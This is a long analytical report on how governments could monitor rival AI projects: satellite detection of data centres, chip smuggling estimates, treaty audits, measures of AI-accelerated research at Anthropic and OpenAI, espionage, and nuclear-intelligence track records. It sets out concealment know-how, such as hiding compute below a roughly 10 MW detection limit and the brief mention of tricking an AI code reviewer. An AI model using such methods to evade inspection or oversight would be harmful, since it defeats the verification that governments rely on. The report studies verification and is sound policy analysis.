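| Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
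| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Oracle, Abilene (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Google, Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Google, Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 |

If the Omaha projection is right, the site's electrical power will grow by two-thirds while its computing power grows four and a half times. An analyst who watched only the cooling equipment would miss most of the increase in computing power.

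Suppose an analyst estimates that a foreign site has 300 MW of IT power but cannot tell which chips it uses. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true power is between 214 and 420 MW. At 0.81 to 1.27 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent, the site could hold about 170,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents. The two errors are unlikely to both be that large and push the count in the same direction, but a twofold range would be quite ordinary.

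Other documents can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six sources on total power for the Abilene site in Texas. These gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. But a government hiding a project would not publish permits or let its contractors publicise their work.

Company announcements can also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares them with images of two sites. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had sought permits for 15. Estimates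 of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

FAS concludes that satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown data centres. The gaps in Epoch AI's coverage support this. The 96 sites it covers have a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and it estimates that on 3 December 2026 they held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most are in the United States. In early 2025, when Epoch AI was tracking individual clusters of chips, it covered only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China, according to its *Coverage*. Few of the missing sites are likely to be secret, since Epoch AI prioritises large sites and works mainly from public sources. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should be able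 to find many more.

### The smallest site a satellite can find

Smaller data centres are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest that can be detected reliably at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size gives off less than half as much heat as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Data centres this large or larger worldwide |
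|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A data centre with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but its cooling equipment is of a kind usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

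The 10 MW figure relies heavily on one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to pick out data centres, and it recognised every one above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, since a program that recognised half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

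However, searching a country for data centres is harder than recognising them in a test sample. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms for analysts to check.

A site below the limit could still train a large AI model. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. At that rate, the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would have used less than 3 MW. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips could have completed V3's main training stage in 11 days. For a model that needed a hundred times as much computing, the same site would take three years, but one with 100,000 chips would take less than four months. The amount of computing possible below the limit also rises as chips improve. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

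All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put the chips inside an existing factory, generate the electricity there, and disconnect the network from the outside world. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that outsiders could not confidently rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. They also use sales data to suggest a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and further work could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million. That would leave a ceiling of about a million, at least ten times the sizes they consider plausible to hide.

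A state could also spread its chips over many small sites. Training a single model this way is slow, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. A government with its own fibre-optic cables could probably do better. Separate sites would also be much less of a handicap for running finished models or many small experiments.

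### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence), with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's stock.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China and combined them. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of these. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, press investigations suggested that about 50,000 chips were missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduces the total because some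 allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that the authorities and the press have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells in a year. Journalists counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI puts sales per dealer anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips, so this estimate is even less certain than the first.

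Combining the two gives a narrower range than either has alone, but this is less reassuring because they aren't independent. Several smuggling cases appear in both. Other published estimates are similar, but they are related too. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, and a third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure.

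Chips are easier to count than anything else an AI project needs, but the high estimate is more than five times the low one. The table shows what each estimate implies, using 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent and Epoch AI's figures, which imply that China had legally bought or made roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The last row assumes that all the smuggled chips are in one place and work as efficiently as DeepSeek's did.

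| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Power needed | 380 MW | 860 MW | 2,080 MW |
| China's total H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled share of the total | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Time to train a model needing 100 times V3's computing | 38 days | 17 days | 7 days |

The power figures are probably too high, since many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer models that need less electricity for the same work. At 0.85 kW, the median would be about 560 MW. That is still far too much to hide in a single building, but a state could divide it among about 60 sites of just under 10 MW each.

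The uncertainty about China's total is smaller, a little under twofold, because the table uses fixed figures for legal and domestic chips. But the national total may be the wrong number for a government worried about one dangerous project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one company to match the best American laboratory. A government cannot tell this from a smuggling estimate, because the estimate does not show where the chips went.

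Satellites may still be able to spot a data centre that uses smuggled chips. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so a company that bought them could put them in an ordinary data centre with cooling towers in plain view. The chips are missing mainly from the manufacturers' ownership records. The Chinese end of the trade leaves some paperwork, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that little of it identifies individual chips. C4ADS searched procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. Buyers often placed them inside large orders for many products. The contracts are good evidence of how the chips get through, but very weak evidence of how many do.

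The estimate also leaves out chips that never enter China. Chinese companies can generally rent computing power in other countries legally, so a state that used satellites to find every data centre in China could still miss much of the computing a Chinese project was using.

### What inspectors and records would add

A state can photograph another country from space without its permission. Most other methods need the rival's cooperation, or a spy who can get the same information.

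Tracking new chips would help most, because it works even when data centres are small. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at these few factories could register each chip and follow it to the data centre where it will run. Chips could also transmit their locations, although an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Tracking would do little about chips that buyers already have, so inspectors would depend on owners to declare those honestly and on searches for any left undeclared.

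The Megaspeed case shows how useful a physical count can be. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI relied on, but Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Sales records alone would not have revealed the gap, because they would have shown a legitimate customer, and satellite images would have shown only ordinary data centres. Suppliers' records also helped expose Libya's nuclear purchases, though in that case spies had to obtain them.

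Electricity records can reveal a data centre in a building that looks ordinary from above. A data centre uses a lot of power steadily, day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and so do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A site drawing 1 MW could also be a hospital or a cold store. Power records are most useful alongside pictures, since a plain warehouse drawing 10 MW needs an explanation. They don't cover a site that generates its own power, and the utility that keeps them may belong to the government hiding the project.

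Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun parts of a declared training run to check that they give the declared result. Vibration and noise sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that combining such measures could keep known chips under control even if the number needed for a dangerous project fell. They are much less hopeful about finding unknown chips. One draft treaty they examine would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but 16 H100s together use only about 21 kW, so satellites are unlikely to find a cluster near that size.

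A state that relies on the threat of sabotage may have no agreement that lets inspectors into its rival's data centres, so it would need to monitor computing power unilaterally. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to do this. It also recommends that the government help to build a fully verifiable data centre, which would show what inspectors could check if a rival ever consented.

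### How much China could hide from a treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to audit each other's data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. The two countries would then move the chips to sites that both could audit.

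The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval, as quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*). *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5%. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China runs a competent covert effort, starting a year before the agreement. It counts chips as hidden unless the United States has "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might still have strong suspicions.

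Even these small percentages amount to many chips, because the world's stock is large and growing. At the end of 2025 it was about 22 million H100-equivalents, so 0.1 to 1.4% would have been 22,000 to 310,000. The group expects a larger stock by the start of its imagined agreement, and its median estimate for the covert project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would later detect it.

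*Introducing Plan A* concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. That does not follow, because the estimate of hidden computing power is a share of the world's total, not of China's. On Epoch AI's figures, China had about 8 or 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.4% of the world's total would then have meant hiding about a sixth of China's own. Hiding the median estimate, 0.5% of the world's total, would have meant hiding about 6% of China's.

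The group's forecasters think a covert project would be slow. They estimate that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even so, *five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement, or being on course to, at around 20%. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

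The estimate is more useful as a best case than as a guide to the present, because today there are no joint audits or agreed register of chips, and a rival has had much longer than a year to prepare. Without the treaty, China could probably hide more chips, but it would have less reason to, since nothing would forbid it from running them openly.

### What a visible data centre is doing

Even an accurate count of a rival's chips would not show who was using them, or for what. Epoch AI often cannot identify a data centre's user, because AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon on terms that both sides keep secret. For a site in Omaha, Nebraska, it estimates the power, chips and cost, but lists the user as Google DeepMind with the note "speculative". A foreign government will find it hard to learn which company or army is using a data centre in Inner Mongolia if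 researchers cannot be sure who is using a well-documented one in Nebraska.

Watching a finished site for longer does not help much. FAS notes that once construction ends, little more than parked vehicles may be visible. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat in patches 3.5 metres across, which might show whether a hall is running, but not whether its chips are training a model. Chips exchange data in a distinctive pattern during training, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network, so an outsider would need a spy or a hacker to see it.

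The owner can also use a data centre for something else without altering the building. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 1% of the computing power at Colossus 2 could repeat V3's main training stage in ten days. Large AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because some chips are always idle or under maintenance, so a change of one percentage point would not stand out from ordinary variation.

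## Unreleased models: what can be seen of research inside an AI company

A data centre gives off heat whether it is serving customers or running experiments, so an observer who wants to know how close a company is to automated AI research has to find out what its researchers are doing. The leading American companies are a good test of whether outsiders can do this. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much AI was speeding up their own work, and Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal data for eleven weeks. A foreign intelligence service could have learned from the published results that AI was speeding up research at both companies, but not by how much, because the available measures differ.

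### How much AI speeds up AI research

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic gave figures for its engineers' code and for how much its researchers thought AI helped them. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. The evaluators inside Anthropic came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Epoch AI's October study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen.

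| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Researchers' estimate of their own output with AI, March | Anthropic | 4 times their output without it |
| Agents' total running time, August | OpenAI | 3.1 workdays per human workday |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided, October | OpenAI | 46%, up from 23% in March |
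| Speed at which Anthropic's models were improving, October | METR | About twice the earlier rate |
| Share of the human method's gain that each model achieved, October | Epoch AI | 15% and 2% |

Anthropic says its figure for code output almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that its researchers' estimate was probably somewhat high too. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code still implies that researchers more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

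Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast the models were improving, since experiments also take computing power and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around fivefold. An analyst who believed the researchers' fourfold estimate would therefore conclude that Anthropic was either close to doubling its pace or far from it, depending on which requirement they used.

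OpenAI's running-time figure is easy to misread. Fortune (2026) described it as three days of "research output" for every day the human researchers worked, but an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for supervision, but a foreign analyst who had read only the announcement might have imagined a much more independent system.

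The results also depend heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

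The kind of automated research that worries MAIM's supporters would require both coding and invention. A state would think the companies were close to it if it judged by coding, but far from it if it judged by Epoch AI's invention test. The invention test is probably the better guide to whether AI could do the research alone, but it covered only two models, and companies have stronger unreleased ones.

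### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's unpublished internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

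The estimate relies on an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Globaia, most of that came from AI helping human researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

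Someone with access only to released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public scores are consistent with progress jumping once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continuing at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule out that explanation. Well-informed outsiders had underestimated the acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

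Anthropic was unsure how much its research had sped up. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a company and its invited evaluators cannot agree whether it has crossed its own threshold, a foreign government has little hope of telling when the company crosses a similar red line.

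METR's view was also limited, because it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR writes that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so a state that stole the redacted passages might still have been unsure of the conclusion.

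### The trouble with a single number

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies track their progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in its first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve and several objections.

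Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for success. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's examples. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a spy who had stolen only the loss figures would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

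Loss figures are also hard to compare across companies. Each company measures loss with its own code, so an analyst can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but cannot tell which company is ahead. A company can also change its figure by reformatting the test. Loss is still useful to someone who can see everything else the company is doing, because researchers use it, before the second stage of training begins, to forecast how strong a model will be.

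### What leaks out

Companies reveal some things about their unreleased models by accident and others to get credit. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Such a result proves that a model with at least that ability exists. Outsiders learn of it only after mathematicians have checked the proof, and the company chooses which results to announce. The result also shows little about whether the model can run a research programme.

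Press reports can be quicker. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of poor results in safety tests. Outsiders thus learned roughly how far the model's development had got and what had gone wrong, but not how capable it was.

Departing staff know far more than they usually say. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". An analyst can learn from public statements like these that some insiders are alarmed, but it is hard to estimate from that when a company will reach dangerous capability. An intelligence officer who talked to a former employee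 privately might learn much more, though that knowledge would start going out of date the day the employee left.

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans months in advance, but they are an ambiguous sign of automation. A company that stops hiring engineers may have replaced them with AI or run out of money. A lack of published research is also ambiguous. The disappearance of physics papers revealed the American bomb project in the 1940s, but an AI company has commercial reasons not to publish its methods.

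Spending may be the most useful of these clues. OpenAI's September report included a chart of how much AI its median researcher used each day, valued at the company's public prices. Willison (2026) noticed that the figure rose from around $160 to $600 within weeks, starting in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The guess is plausible because, by OpenAI's account, the company was running training experiments on Astra models by then. But Willison could make it only about six weeks later, and only because OpenAI had published the chart. By November the median was $2,400 a day, and the heaviest users were using up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A more expensive model would raise these figures even if researchers did no more work with it.

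Spending on computing can also stay level while the research changes substantially. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced project, because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A satellite measuring the heat from OpenAI's data centres would probably have detected nothing unusual that week.

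### What Washington can see

The US government can ask American companies for information and sometimes compel them to provide it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is not entirely voluntary in practice. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

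Early access to a finished model is useful for finding out whether it can design a cyberattack, but much less useful for judging how close a company is to automated research. If researchers use a new model for three months before its release, officials who receive it 30 days before release first see it two months after it began helping to build its successor. A company that kept a model entirely for its own research would have no release date to count back from. Testing a model also does not show how many copies the company runs, what experiments they carry out or who chooses those experiments.

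It is hard to say how much more the government learns in private. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. On the public evidence, METR's handful of staff may have seen more of Anthropic's research than federal officials had. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A subpoena could give Congress the redacted material, which no foreign government could legally obtain, but Congress would be reading about October's research some months later.

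### Experiments on eight chips

Even a state that could see every large data centre would miss much of the early research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out about half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total.

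A single server with eight H100s, running at the speed DeepSeek achieved in training V3, would complete 10²¹ operations in a little over four days. Renting the chips would cost about $1,600 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. V3's main training stage took more than 3,000 times as many operations.

This makes invention look easier to hide than it is, because Barnett counted ideas that made it into a successful model, and a company also has to use computing power on the ideas that fail. Researchers told Scher's sources that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. Other research he cites found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale at which developers use them. Someone with a single server could have a brilliant idea but would need far more chips to find out whether it works at large scale.

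Whether that helps an observer depends on what else the large chips are used for. Scher writes about an international agreement to halt such research, under which inspectors would monitor all the large data centres and could check training code for unfamiliar methods. A secret group would then have to test its ideas in a monitored data centre or at a hidden site. Under MAIM without such an agreement, OpenAI or DeepSeek can validate an idea in a known data centre, alongside thousands of ordinary jobs. Nobody has settled how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research, so an outsider also cannot confidently infer a company's pace from its chips.

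### Whistleblowers, interviews and code review

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering probably the most effective against secret projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offering them and their families asylum. The number of people who matter is fairly small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. One well-placed researcher could reveal a project's purpose, which is not visible in overhead photographs.

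A state could hear from a whistleblower without its rival's consent, so this method would also work under MAIM. But as AI takes over the research, a project needs fewer people, and fewer of them understand the whole of it. The number of potential informants could therefore shrink just as the project becomes dangerous.

Interviews need the other government's cooperation. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may already question staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher suggests letting an AI researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent abuse by the inspectors. But a scientist working on a secret state project might say very little with an official from that state in the room. METR conducted its interviews under much friendlier conditions, and its staff still came away with a wide range of estimates.

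Code review could reveal the most. Inspectors would have an AI system read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only apparent violations, so that no human inspector would have to see trade secrets. The same records might show how much of the work people were still doing, as well as any use of banned methods. The inspectors would have to make sure the company had handed over all its code, and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer or written code to get past it. Scher does not think the technology is ready, and no company would let a hostile state run such a review without an agreement.

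### Spying that also helps the spy catch up

A state without an agreement can still try to steal the same records. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the strongest intelligence services, with 1,000 or more staff, could hack a company's network while recruiting agents at every level of the company. They could also study a data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to a model's design. A model's weights may fill terabytes, but an insider with unrestricted access could copy them easily.

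The best evidence of a rival's progress is often also what a competitor would need to match it. The surest way to measure an unreleased model is to steal its weights and test it, which also gives the thief the model. A spy who reads experiment logs to see whether AI is choosing the experiments will also learn which experiments worked. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, so a few sentences in an intelligence report could save the spy's own country months of work. Klaus Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos warned Moscow about the American atomic bomb and gave it technical details for building its own.

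Anthropic said that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That category included most of what METR had found most informative about Anthropic's pace.

A government might welcome the chance to steal a rival's methods, since that could close the gap that made it consider sabotage. But the theft would also bring a second country closer to automated research, and the victim could not tell whether the thief had wanted to monitor it or overtake it. Either way, the victim would have good reason to tighten its security, which would make it harder to watch.

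Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A rival could learn a good deal about Anthropic's progress from these figures without learning how to copy it. Publishing them would still have a commercial cost. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he conceded that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A foreign government would also need some reason to believe the numbers. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check them, but Beijing might not trust evaluators invited by an American company.

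## How AI projects compare with nuclear ones as targets for intelligence

Historians tend to study intelligence estimates that went wrong, so the best-known cases may make the agencies look worse than they were. A few researchers have graded larger numbers of estimates, but they disagree about whether American analysts more often overestimated or underestimated nuclear programmes, partly because they counted different things.

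### Grading the nuclear estimates

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American estimates of 16 countries that apparently sought the bomb, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, an article in the University of Chicago's magazine, he found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. An early version of the study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), attributes the errors mainly to policy, and less to culture, organisations and institutions. Montgomery thought existing policy often distorted analysts' conclusions. When he and Adam Mount published the finished study in 2014 as *Misestimation*, its abstract no longer named policy as the main cause.

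Montgomery's example of this distortion was North Korea. American warnings about its uranium programme became more alarming in the early 2000s as relations worsened, and in 2010 he considered them dubious. That November, Siegfried Hecker's hosts at Yongbyon showed him two halls full of centrifuges. If North Korea was among the nine overestimates because of its uranium programme, reclassifying it would leave eight out of 16. The timing also doesn't establish that worsening relations distorted the warnings, because new evidence of centrifuge purchases could have alarmed both analysts and policymakers.

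Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, used Cold War archives to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. By his calculations, American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong about half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

Both researchers could be right. Montgomery graded countries and chose only those that seemed to have sought a bomb. Bollfrass calculated the share of estimates that were correct, which can be high even if an agency fails when it matters most. An agency that judged a country correctly for ten years and then missed its decision to build a bomb in the eleventh would be right 91% of the time.

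Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, graded predictions in National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966 about which countries would seek nuclear weapons. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, analysts were right 49% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 87% from 1960 onwards. They also became better at judging how certain to be. In the first two years, only 6 of the 14 outcomes they treated as certain happened, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

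Miller also calculates Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the probability an analyst gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). For countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, the score improved from 0.520 to 0.065. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the early analysts did.

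Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early failures. New satellites probably don't explain the improvement, because estimates also improved for allies such as West Germany and Japan, which the Corona satellites were not targeting. Overconfidence remains common, but it may be fairly easy to reduce. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their assessments of uncertainty.

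All these scores are incomplete, and they could overstate or understate agencies' accuracy. If a country hid a programme so well that nobody ever found it, an estimate that it had none would count as correct. Agencies may also have successes that they still keep secret. Montgomery's study covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb, and Miller left out 54 predictions because words such as "might" made them impossible to grade.

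### What inspectors added

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well inspectors and sensors had enforced three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, American–Soviet limits on them, and bans on testing them. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, but it had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Even a system that caught only half of all violations would have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three.

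Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that declared nuclear material was still where it should be, so they missed Iraq's uranium enrichment at undeclared sites. Governments responded with stronger rules in the Additional Protocol, under which a state lets inspectors visit nearly any location, interview people in its nuclear programme, and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material.

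More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol, but many have not. The IAEA still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look for secret sites. Inspections seem to help those agencies in turn, since Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates tended to be more accurate where inspections were stricter. Inspections may not be the whole reason, because governments with little to hide are probably both more willing to accept them and easier to judge.

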